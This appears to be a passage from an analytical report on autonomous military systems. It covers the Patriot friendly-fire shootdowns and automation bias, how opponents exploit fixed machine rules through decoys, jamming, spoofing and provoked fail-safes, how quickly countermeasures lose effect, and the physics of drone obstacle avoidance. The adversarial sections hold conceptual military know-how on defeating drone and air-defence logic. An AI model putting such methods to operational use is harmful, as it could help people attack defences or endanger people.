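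An operator could check a label by calling up data that showed whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. Riggs's unnamed sources say that White's jet appeared as a credible missile heading for the battery, and that the crew fired before anyone could check the data. At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the label for the second F/A-18 in White's flight changed from unknown to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to fire but had more time, so they waited and examined the flight data, and the pilot survived.

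### Which failures belonged to the rules?

The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles are the clearest case of brittleness. The software applied them as designed, and any battery running it would probably have classified another jet on the same descent as a missile if the jet sent no transponder reply. The software also counted a missing reply as evidence of hostility. That makes sense if friendly transponders nearly always work, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises.

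The Tornado's failed power supply was an ordinary equipment failure, and the missing codes and communications equipment were failures of preparation. Better software would have made these failures less dangerous, but it couldn't have supplied the missing equipment. The false tracks were partly a sensing problem, because interference made the system register a missile that wasn't there. The automatic mode then turned that error into a launch. Hawley mainly criticizes this mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the decision.

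Tighter criteria, however, might have failed to recognise an anti-radiation missile if Iraq had possessed one that Western intelligence didn't know about. Where the flight profiles of aircraft and missiles overlap, moving the limits trades false alarms against missed missiles, much as changing the quadcopter's penalty for entering a forbidden zone trades one kind of error against another. A working transponder or a link to the wider air picture can reduce both kinds of error, so the equipment failures mattered a great deal.

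Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships at close range, made a similar error, though far fewer other things had gone wrong. In February 1991, Iraq fired missiles toward a group of allied ships in the Persian Gulf, and the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy the missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was set to acquire targets automatically. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, causing no serious injuries. The gun's rules could not account for the friendly ship in the line of fire.

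### Why the crews trusted the screen

In 2004, the Army asked Hawley and his colleagues to investigate the shootdowns. They read the records, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports their conclusion that the crews had shown *automation bias*, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias watch the machine less carefully and accept its answers too readily. Hawley traces it partly to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate every function they can and leave the operators to catch the errors.

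Hawley argues that people are very bad at catching the machine's mistakes, even though this sounds easier than controlling the whole system by hand. An operator has less to do from moment to moment and more indicators to watch. The general who requested the investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Because the machine is usually right, checking it seems pointless, and attention drifts. The operator also gets less practice at the underlying job. When the machine does make a mistake, an out-of-practice operator has to notice it, work out what is happening and intervene, perhaps within a minute.

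Training made this worse. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, crews had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

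His investigation took place after the event and was not an experiment comparing crews with different training. It is also unclear what a well-trained crew would have done with a missile symbol coming straight at them and a minute to decide, given that most of Patriot's engagements in the war were against real missiles. But Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and an officer on the later inquiry told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. Crews also behaved differently once they had reason to doubt the screen. On the day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the battery involved had lost contact with battalion headquarters when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but if they had been real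 missiles, holding fire could have killed the crew.

### The missiles Patriot stopped

Nobody could have run Patriot entirely by hand. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The software could also help crews hold their fire. A military spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

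The 2003 war did not fully test Patriot. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports the analyst Victoria Samson's view that the system had faced slower, easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 and could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets.

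Hawley supports highly automated air defence for some purposes, since a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm any crew trying to approve each shot. People also make fatal identification errors when no automatic mode is involved. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) attributes this to commanders having more information than they could process, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is plausible if the automation helps people combine and check information. It is a weaker argument for letting a machine fire based on its own identification when friendly aircraft are nearby, and CNAS considers a quick return to human control especially important in that situation.

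### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

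The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Armed Forces Journal describes. This removed the ambiguity in the order to bring launchers to ready. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels. For British aircraft, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was working on the recommendations.

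Training changed less. Hawley found in 2017 that it was still too short for such a complicated system and that routine reassignments moved people before they became truly proficient. Operational tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for.

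## How can an opponent exploit fixed rules?

Accidents occasionally expose a bad rule, but an opponent looks for the cases it handles badly and creates them on purpose. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in the Iraq War met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile by accident. An enemy who knew those criteria could have sent up decoys that met them, so that the battery wasted its missiles, or designed a real attack to fall just outside them.

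In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory described the battlefield as an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". He expected the enemy to shoot at machines, jam their links, feed them misleading data and infect them with malware. He also argued that no machine could rely on preprogrammed or pretrained assumptions about how others would behave, because so many kinds of machines and people would be present. The paper presents a vision of future warfare and does not test it, but simple arithmetic supports its starting point.

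Suppose a drone's rules mishandle one situation in 10,000, and the drone meets 100 situations on each mission. If the situations arise by chance, it fails on about one mission in 100, which a large fleet can tolerate. An opponent who finds the mishandled situation and can reproduce it will cause a failure on every mission. The software is the same, but the one-in-10,000 rate only measured how often the situation arose by chance.

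*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) separates natural failures from those that attackers cause, and both from unexpected inputs. The quadcopter at the crossroads responds the same way to smoke from a burning depot and smoke released to block its path, but only an opponent will deliberately put smoke there again the next day.

An opponent doesn't need the source code to exploit fixed rules. Watching a machine respond the same way to the same cue several times may be enough, and the manuals for PX4 and ArduPilot are public. Deterministic behavior helps engineers replay a failure, but it also helps an opponent predict what the machine will do.

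### The two-route game

Suppose a supply robot travels every day from a depot to a forward position. The short road takes 10 minutes and the long road takes 14. An enemy team can lie in wait on only one road at a time. If the robot always takes the short road, the team will catch it every day once they learn the rule.

If the robot's software instead chooses a road at random before each trip, with equal odds, the team will meet the robot half the time whichever road they guard, and switching between roads won't help them. If the robot takes the short road with probability *p* and the team guards it with probability *q*, the chance of an ambush is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *p* is ½, this comes to ½ whatever *q* is. If *p* were 0.7, the team could wait on the short road every day and succeed 70 per cent of the time. Choosing with equal odds lengthens the average trip only slightly, from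 10 minutes to 12.

*Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games* (Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron, 2016) proves a general version for a single ambush that does equal damage anywhere. With *k* routes that share no point along the way, the traveller does best by choosing each with probability 1/*k*, and the chance of an ambush is then also 1/*k*. Two roads that cross the same bridge count as one route, because the team can wait at the bridge. In one of the paper's examples, three roads leave the start, but every path then passes through one of two points, so the chance of an ambush is one in two, not one in three.

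Equal odds are a mistake if an ambush would do more damage on one road. Suppose the long road is far from help, so an ambush there would do twice as much damage. The robot should then take it on only one trip in three, chosen at random, which makes the expected loss per trip two-thirds of the damage from a short-road ambush, wherever the team waits. If the robot used equal odds, the team would wait on the long road and raise the expected loss to the full damage from a short-road ambush.

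The game also assumes that both sides commit to their choices before the trip begins. If an enemy drone sees the robot leave and the ambush team can move in time, choosing at random doesn't help. Even when it works, a robot that makes one trip a day has only a one-in-eight chance of avoiding an ambush for three days.

Choosing the road at random also makes the robot less predictable to its own side. Under the fixed rule, sentries knew which road it would use, gunners knew where not to fire, and engineers had one road to clear of mines. Now they all have to consider two roads, and a sentry may mistake the robot for an enemy vehicle. The robot could announce its choice by radio, but the enemy might intercept or jam the message. Staff could instead choose a month's routes at random in advance and distribute the list, but an enemy who captured a copy could also predict the robot's route. Random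 choice is also suitable only when every option is acceptable, so no commander would want it to decide whether a weapon fires.

### Decoys and camouflage

An opponent can exploit a fixed rule with decoys, which meet its condition without being what the programmer had in mind, or with camouflage, which keeps the real thing from meeting it. Russia has used decoys on a large scale since 2024, according to War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, whose author fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys. The foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones carry a lens that makes them look much like an armed Shahed drone on radar. According to media reports, they make up half of the drones in Russian swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

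If a rule made a battery fire one $500,000 interceptor at every such track, 50 decoys would cost Russia at most $500,000 and the defenders $25 million. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that defenders used $1.2 million rockets against Russian decoys over Poland in the autumn of 2025.

A rule to ignore anything that looks like a Gerbera decoy would be no better, because by early 2026 Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* was reporting that Gerberas also carried small attack drones. Ukraine's cheaper solution is to build interceptors such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. Defenders can afford to shoot at decoys at that price, so identifying them matters less.

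Decoys can also exploit a requirement for confirmation. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which a unit placed inflatable artillery beside transmitters that imitated real radio traffic. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or scout to confirm that guns were there, and fired on the decoys three times. The unit had radars ready to detect the incoming rounds. People made these decisions, but a machine with the rule "fire when a radio signal and an image agree" would also have fired on the decoys.

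War on the Rocks' *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes deception that presents an enemy with too many possibilities from deception that makes him confident of a false one. A radar crew facing 100 similar tracks has the first problem, and the gunners who shot at inflatable artillery had the second. Fixed rules are especially vulnerable to the second kind, because once a rule's condition is met, nothing in the rule makes the machine check further before acting.

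The same article cites Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles from 1914 to 1969. Attackers who used neither deception nor surprise suffered one casualty for every 1.1 they inflicted. Deception alone raised the figure to 1.3, surprise alone to 2.0, and the two together to 6.3. Armies that could achieve both were probably better prepared in other ways, so deception may not account for the whole difference. These battles involved deceiving people, and nobody has comparable figures for machines.

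Troops can hide from drones by choosing when and where to move. Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones are least able to see them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

### Jamming and false position signals

*Jamming* drowns a radio signal in noise, while *spoofing* supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A receiver can often detect that it has lost its signal, so jamming tends to trigger whichever fail-safe the programmer chose. Spoofing may not trigger any fail-safe, because a false position can look as valid as the quadcopter's drifting estimate did. An opponent who could control the error in a drone's position estimate could shift where the drone places the edge of the forbidden zone, and so use its own safety rule to turn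 it.

Spoofing is harder for an attacker than jamming. The radio links of many small Ukrainian drones hop between frequencies in a pattern that an enemy could in theory predict and imitate. But in *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen finds that Russian forces are far more effective at broadband noise than at systematic spoofing. He judges that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet, though the video that pilots steer by remains very vulnerable. This evidence covers radio links, not satellite navigation, but it suggests that noise can sometimes work even when the attacker does not know the opponent's rule in detail.

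### Provoking a known response

An opponent can exploit a drone's fail-safe rules even when they work as designed. A drone that flies home when it loses its link can lead an observer to its operator, and one that lands when it can no longer determine its position may land where the enemy can collect it.

On 12 October 2026 Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, described flying cheap drones toward an enemy to make it turn on its radars and active jammers. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* reports that headquarters could then target the emissions. Price also proposed putting decoy transmitters on ground robots to suggest that his troops would breach an obstacle in one place while they prepared to breach it elsewhere. He was describing both as concepts. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S.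 Army* (Trevithick, 2026) presents deception as an emerging primary task for uncrewed machines. Baiting air defences is an old tactic, but cheap drones make it possible to use it more often.

People also respond predictably. In January 2025 the Pokrovsk veteran made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that Ukraine might already have lost. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker there to check. Soldiers who fall for the trick once can stay in the bunker the next time, but a rule-coded machine will respond the same way until someone changes the rule.

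The same author describes Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2026 that combined false signatures with strikes and heavy jamming. Its commander called deception a key factor, but he had an interest in saying so, and the effect of deception is hard to separate from that of the strikes and jamming.

### Replies and their limits

Extra sensors help against chance errors, but their agreement means little if one cause misleads them all, as with the Patriot batteries. An opponent can create such a cause by building a decoy that fools several sensors at once. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, favour combining different types of data because one type can resolve ambiguities in another. However, Bagchi and colleagues list combining sensor data when an opponent is actively deceiving the sensors among the unsolved problems.

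Extra sensors still make deception more expensive. The Pokrovsk veteran puts high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000 and a basic first-person-view attack drone at about $400, excluding its specialised sensor and explosive. A decoy meant only to use up such drones should therefore cost less than $400, but one that imitates heat and radio emissions as well as shape currently costs much more. The more expensive decoy may still be worthwhile if it protects something valuable or diverts an attack.

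Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* notes that systems guided by lasers or terrain maps avoid interference with satellite signals. But smoke can block a laser, and shelling can make a map of a town out of date within days. A fibre-optic cable between the drone and its pilot protects the control link from jamming. According to the Kyiv Independent, however, a 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. The cable also doesn't help a drone get past the nets that Ukraine hangs along its supply roads.

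A drone's software can check its data for contradictions. If the satellite position jumps 150 metres while the accelerometers show steady flight, one of them must be wrong. Accelerometer errors accumulate, though, so the check has to allow some disagreement, and a false position within that tolerance will pass. Tightening the tolerance causes more false alarms. The drone also needs a rule for choosing which source to use when the two conflict. If it always rejects the satellite position, an opponent can make it abandon a good signal by disturbing it just enough to fail the check.

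### How long a countermeasure lasts

Each of these replies gives the opponent something new to study. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. His best-known example was the satellite-guided Excalibur shell, whose hit rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming.

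The speeds are less certain than they sound, though the accounts agree that Excalibur's decline was steep. In remarks reported by Defense One (2024), Patt put the figure for radios at about three weeks and said Excalibur declined over "a few months". Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted, also showed a fall over months, to below 10 per cent. Kyiv Post cautioned that factors besides jamming might have contributed.

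A side can quickly lose an advantage that depends on a service somebody else controls. By January 2026, Russian developers were adding Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale, which extended the drones' range. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* soon reported that Russian targeting had suffered.

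Deception and surprise also become less effective with repetition. The Pokrovsk veteran suggests, as a hypothesis, that a new decoy works best the first time it is used, before the enemy collects examples and retrains its software. Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia face a similar difficulty. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), drawing on a RUSI report, says that Ukraine must launch 100 to 150 drones for ten to get through, and that even successful attacks combining drones and missiles are "rarely repeatable".

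The harm a countermeasure does therefore depends on how fast the other side can change its software. Suppose a weapon works fully for two weeks and then not at all until its programmers update it. It works two-thirds of the time if an update takes one week, but only one-seventh of the time if an update takes twelve. Patt reported that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 per cent efficiency, while units that relied on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20 per cent. He did not define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may be better in other respects.

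Some updates remain effective. The maker of JDAM guided bombs supplied a patch against jamming, and Defence Blog's *US-made weapons in Ukraine struggle against Russian jamming* reported that Ukraine continued to use the bombs. Updating a system within a single engagement is much harder. AFCEA quoted a speaker on a US Army electronic-warfare panel who doubted that anyone would be able, within the next ten years, to identify a drone and create a counter to it while it was still in flight.

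Faster updates also leave less time to test a new rule against the old ones. A team with only a week to respond to a new jammer may fix the weakness the enemy was exploiting but introduce another that the enemy has not yet found.

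## How does sense-and-avoid work, and what sets its speed limit?

Sensor range, latency and motor strength limit how fast a drone can fly and still avoid obstacles. A software update can change how the drone responds to an obstacle, but it does little to increase sensor range or motor strength.

### From echo to sidestep

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) timed the steps of avoidance on a two-kilogram quadcopter that used a car radar to dodge thrown balls.

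The radar sends out a burst of radio pulses 100 times a second. After each burst, it reports the points where the echo is much stronger than the background, with their distance, direction and speed toward or away from the drone. The software corrects those speeds for the drone's own movement and tilt, because otherwise a wall would appear to move toward a drone flying at it. To complete *detection*, the software then discards stationary points and groups the rest into objects.

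*Tracking* combines successive detections into an estimate of where the ball is going. The *decision* step predicts how close the ball will come and triggers a dodge if the distance is too small. The software then computes a sideways acceleration and sends it as a *command* to the autopilot, which tilts the drone so its motors push it aside.

Processing one burst took about 14 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Deciding took a median of 61 milliseconds in the indoor flights, and the median time from first detection to command was 75 milliseconds. Moving 0.8 metres aside at the drone's maximum acceleration takes another 330 milliseconds, more than four times as long as all the computing.

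These timings start when the radar first detects the ball. If the ball has already covered half the distance by then, the detection range is shorter, but the measured latency is the same.

### What each sensor can detect

Two cameras side by side can measure distances that a single ordinary camera doesn't record, because a nearby object appears in a slightly different place in each picture. This difference shrinks as the object gets farther away, so the error in the estimate grows with the square of the distance. If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart, have a focal length of 600 pixels and match points to within a quarter of a pixel, the error is about 10 centimetres for a tree 5 metres away but 1.7 metres for one 20 metres away. A blank wall gives the software nothing to match, as a chapter in the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, points out.

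Each pixel in an *event camera* reports a change in brightness as it happens, without waiting for a full picture. Vision Systems Design's *Unique image processing algorithms increase drone reaction speeds* describes a pair of these cameras that took an average of 3.5 milliseconds to detect thrown objects. The pair could locate an object to within 5 to 10 centimetres, but only up to 2 metres away.

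When the drone itself moves, every edge in the scene triggers these pixels. Software can filter out the background to isolate a moving object, but *An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) notes that this also hides static obstacles. A drone with that filter might fly into a tree.

Event cameras are promising for detecting thin wires. In *Skyshield*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared sensors on a steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and a kite string 0.33 millimetres thick. A depth camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, missed both. A high-resolution colour camera captured only faint traces that background clutter easily obscured, while the event camera detected both clearly. As a wire moves across an event camera's view, its leading and trailing edges produce a close pair of opposite brightness changes, which a neural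 network can learn to recognise. The network took 21 milliseconds to mark the wires and was much more accurate than two older line-detection methods, but the team did not test whether a drone could dodge a wire in time.

Lidar works in the dark and measures distance precisely. The lidar on SUPER, a research drone built by University of Hong Kong researchers, is accurate to less than a centimetre at around 70 metres and can detect cables 2.5 millimetres thick, according to heise's *Chinese drone autonomously avoids obstacles at 72 km/h*. The university says SUPER has flown through dense forest at night. The NATO chapter, written around 2015, described laser scanners as too complex and expensive for most consumer products, but *Flying through cluttered and dynamic environments with LiDAR* (2025) lists an affordable price among the reasons researchers now put them on drones.

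The 70-metre range does not apply to every obstacle. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is 7 centimetres at 20 metres, so a thin wire can lie between them. Even when a beam hits the wire, most of its light passes by, so the echo is weak. Repeated scans at slightly different angles help fill the gaps but take time.

Smoke scatters the light that cameras and lidar depend on, but 77-gigahertz radar waves mostly pass through it because they are about 4 millimetres long, much larger than a smoke particle. Leaves are larger than the waves and reflect them, so radar can't easily detect objects through a wood. Mandaokar and Rinner's radar could distinguish two objects by distance only if one was at least about 23 centimetres farther away than the other, and its angular detail was poorer than a camera's or a lidar's. The world model may therefore omit a gap between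 two branches. A long metal cable reflects radar strongly when the beam hits it squarely, but at other angles it can deflect most of the signal away from the receiver.

| | Ordinary cameras | Event cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance error grows quickly | About 3 m in thrown-object tests | About 70 m on SUPER | 8 to 10 m for thrown balls, much more for large metal objects |
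| Sensor delay | 17 to 26 ms | 7 ms | Depends on scan rate | 10 ms per burst |
| Fine detail | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Darkness | Poor | Poor at low contrast | Good | Good |
| Smoke and dust | Poor | Poor | Poor if dense | Good |
| Foliage | Good in daylight | Many distracting edges | Good, though leaves hide what is behind them | Poor at finding gaps |
| Thin wires | Faint | Good in one test | Missed the thinnest | Depends on angle |

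Combining two sensors can cover some of these weaknesses, but it adds weight and requires more power and processing. Lidar and radar also transmit signals that an enemy may detect.

### The formula for the speed limit

Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how much latency a robot can tolerate when it flies among static obstacles without slowing down. This limit depends on the robot's speed, sensing range and maximum acceleration. Mandaokar and Rinner extended the analysis to moving obstacles, added the software's decision time, and required the drone to keep its distance throughout the encounter.

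Let *v* be the drone's speed and *u* the obstacle's speed toward it, so that the distance between them shrinks at *v* + *u*. The drone detects the obstacle at range *R*. Their centres must stay at least *S* apart, where *S* is the drone's safety radius plus the obstacle's, so the drone has a distance of *R* − *S* in which to act. It needs a time *t* to start responding and a time *e* to move aside. It is safe if (*v* + *u*)(*t* + *e*) is no more than *R* − *S*, which gives

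*v* ≤ (*R* − *S*)/(*t* + *e*) − *u*

In a head-on encounter, the drone has to move sideways a distance *S*. At a constant acceleration *a*, it covers ½*ae*² in time *e*, so *e* = √(2*S*/*a*).

For a static obstacle such as a pole, with *S* at 0.8 metres, *t* at 0.075 seconds and *a* at 10 metres per second squared (roughly the acceleration of a falling object), *u* is zero and *e* is 0.4 seconds. A drone facing a wide wall can't sidestep it and has to brake, so the table also gives the fastest speed from which it could stop 0.8 metres from the wall with the same latency and acceleration. The detection ranges are illustrative and do not describe particular sensors.

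| Detection range | Fastest safe speed when sidestepping | Fastest safe speed when braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | about 40 m/s | about 19 m/s |
| 5 m | 8.8 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.5 m/s | 4.2 m/s |

Lost detection range can matter more than processor speed. If smoke cuts the range from 20 metres to 5, the speed limit for sidestepping an obstacle falls from 40 metres a second to 8.8. Eliminating all latency would then raise the limit only to 10.5, while one more metre of range would raise it to 10.9.

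Mandaokar and Rinner found the same pattern when they put Falanga and colleagues' sensor delays into the earlier formula. With a sensing range of 2 metres, a single ordinary camera with a 26-millisecond delay allows a top speed of 3.38 metres a second. An event camera with a 7-millisecond delay allows 3.49, about 3 per cent more.

Latency still matters. If the drone in the example took half a second to respond, its limit at 5 metres would be 4.7 metres a second, little more than half its earlier limit. Faster processing helps a slow system a great deal, but it helps less once most of the time is spent moving the drone.

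An approaching obstacle lowers the drone's speed limit by the obstacle's own speed. The helicopter that was too fast for the quadcopter's 30-metre laser, for example, was approaching at 60 metres a second. If *S* is 10 metres, because the helicopter is large, the drone needs 1.4 seconds to move aside and can tolerate a total closing speed of only about 13 metres a second. The formula then gives a negative speed for the drone, so even hovering would not be safe.

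Avoiding aircraft therefore requires detection at much longer distances. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports flight tests in which a system avoided other aircraft using only cameras, at closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres an hour, or 40 metres a second. Suppose an aircraft at that closing speed has to stay 50 metres clear, takes one second to respond and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. It must detect the other aircraft about 270 metres away.

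### What the formula leaves out

A quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds this delay to Falanga and colleagues' analysis. If tilting takes a tenth of a second, the speed limit in the 5-metre example falls from 8.8 to 7.3 metres a second.

*Localization matters too* (2024) lists errors in position, along with latency and sensing range, among the factors that limit safe speed. One way to allow for these errors is to increase *S*. Adding a metre in the 5-metre example leaves less distance in which to act and requires a longer sidestep, so the limit falls to 4.7 metres a second. A metre is a realistic margin for radar. Mandaokar and Rinner's average errors reached 0.93 metres sideways and 0.87 metres vertically, about as large as *S* itself, and their controller aimed for an extra metre of sideways clearance.

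The formula also assumes free space beside the drone. The drone in the example moves 0.8 metres sideways in 0.4 seconds, reaching 4 metres a second, and needs another 0.8 metres to stop, so it uses 1.6 metres in all. In *EdgeFlowNet* (Raju, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a small drone with a forward-facing camera flew among cardboard boxes. It succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and in some of the failures it overcorrected and hit a box at its side, where it had no sensor. In a wood, a drone that sidesteps one tree can easily hit another.

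### The 2026 radar experiments

Mandaokar and Rinner first tested the system with the drone stationary. They swung a tennis ball, a handball and a basketball at it from a stand 390 times, 300 in light or darkness and 90 in smoke. The software computed a dodge but did not carry it out. It triggered correctly in 89 per cent of the trials. In smoke, it triggered for 97 per cent of the basketball trials but only 70 per cent of the tennis ball trials, because a small ball returns a weak echo. An ordinary camera could not capture the ball in darkness or smoke.

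In the 20 indoor flights, the drone hovered or flew forward at 1 metre a second while a person held a safety rope attached to it. Half the flights were in the dark. The researchers threw only the basketball, which had triggered the system most reliably, at an average of 6.4 metres a second. The drone dodged every throw, and the person never had to use the rope.

Outdoors, they removed the rope and threw all three balls in daylight. All 39 of the drone's avoidance manoeuvres succeeded, 24 while hovering and 15 while flying forward, at closing speeds up to 14.6 metres a second. In eight other flights, the balls passed at least a metre away or moved away from the drone, and it correctly ignored them.

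In five of the indoor flights and seven of the 15 forward manoeuvres outdoors, the drone responded too late for the formula to guarantee that it would avoid the thrown object. It still avoided the object, partly because the formula assumes a head-on throw and ignores the drone's braking as it moves aside. A drone flying above the speed limit may therefore still avoid a collision, but it is not guaranteed to.

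The drone succeeded in all 59 attempts, which is a good result for a first system of this kind. But a drone that failed 5 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing the same, and the result is little evidence of how the drone would perform in conditions the researchers did not test.

The biggest difference from combat is that the drone's software ignored anything moving over the ground at less than 1 metre a second. This kept walls from setting off the system, but it also excluded trees, cables, parked vehicles and slow walkers. The drone would not have tried to avoid the pole in the worked example, and while dodging a ball it would have ignored a tree beside it.

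The system could also miss very fast objects. The radar could not measure speeds above about 16 metres a second without ambiguity, so the software treated any point at 14.6 or more as unreliable and set its speed to zero. If the drone were hovering, the next filter would then probably discard the point as stationary. An attack drone approaching at 40 metres a second might not count as an obstacle. Engineers could configure the radar for higher speeds, but the existing configuration already used most of each 10-millisecond frame for pulses and left the rest for processing.

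The researchers tested the system in smoke only while the drone was stationary, and they left the problem of avoiding several objects at once to future work. None of the flights included dust, foliage, jamming or an opponent trying to defeat the system. The tests may have been harder than combat in one respect, because they used small non-metallic balls, which reflect radar poorly. Another drone or a vehicle should be detectable from farther away.

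### Missed obstacles and false alarms

A detector treats a signal as an obstacle only if the signal is strong enough to pass a set threshold. Mandaokar and Rinner set their radar's threshold at 15 decibels, so an echo had to be about 32 times as powerful as the background around it. With a lower threshold, the radar might detect a tennis ball farther away, and the formula would then permit a higher speed. But more stray echoes would also pass, and the drone might dodge things that weren't there.

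Another way to reduce false alarms is to require the same signal to appear more than once. As with the two Patriot batteries, though, the second signal adds little evidence if one cause, such as drifting smoke or a swaying branch, produces both.

Confirmation also takes time. A lidar that completes ten scans a second needs another 0.2 seconds for two more scans. In the 5-metre example, that delay reduces the speed limit from 8.8 to 6.2 metres a second. The quadcopter's single-scan filter against insects has the same effect.

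Mandaokar and Rinner measured the effect of slower data by replaying the 300 throws in light and darkness. Assuming a head-on approach, the software triggered early enough to guarantee a miss in 283 throws when it used all 100 measurements a second, but in only 183 when it used every third measurement. Most of the loss involved the tennis ball. When they used each ball's actual path instead of assuming a head-on approach, the count fell only from 298 to 288. A short delay therefore matters most when the drone detects an object late and the object is coming straight at it.

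The stationary experiments produced no false triggers, but none of the tests took place among swaying branches or flying debris. A branch moving toward the drone at more than 1 metre a second could pass the filter that removes stationary objects. Raising the speed threshold would exclude more branches, but also some slow-moving drones and people.

The best sensitivity setting depends on where the drone is flying. Over an open field, an unnecessary sidestep uses only a little time and battery, so it makes sense to respond to weak signals. Between two walls, the same sidestep could send the drone into one of them, while waiting for confirmation could leave too little room to avoid a real obstacle. Flying more slowly makes both errors less dangerous but also makes the drone easier to shoot down.

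## Can any planner guarantee safe movement through dense obstacles?

A planner can guarantee that a drone will avoid collisions for a short time if its assumptions about the obstacles hold. It cannot guarantee this indefinitely in every environment, and above a certain speed even a perfect map may not help. The speed limit calculated from detection range and latency assumes free space beside the obstacle, which a forest often lacks.

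### A random forest

Suppose trees stand at random, with an average of 0.1 per square metre, and the radii of a tree and the drone add up to 0.4 metres. The drone hits any tree whose centre lies within 0.4 metres of its path, so a straight run of *L* metres sweeps a strip 0.8 metres wide, which contains 0.08*L* tree centres on average. That is one tree every 12.5 metres, which is also the mean length of a clear straight run. The chance that a run is clear is e^(−0.08*L*), which is 37 per cent for 12.5 metres but only about 1.8 per cent for 50 metres.

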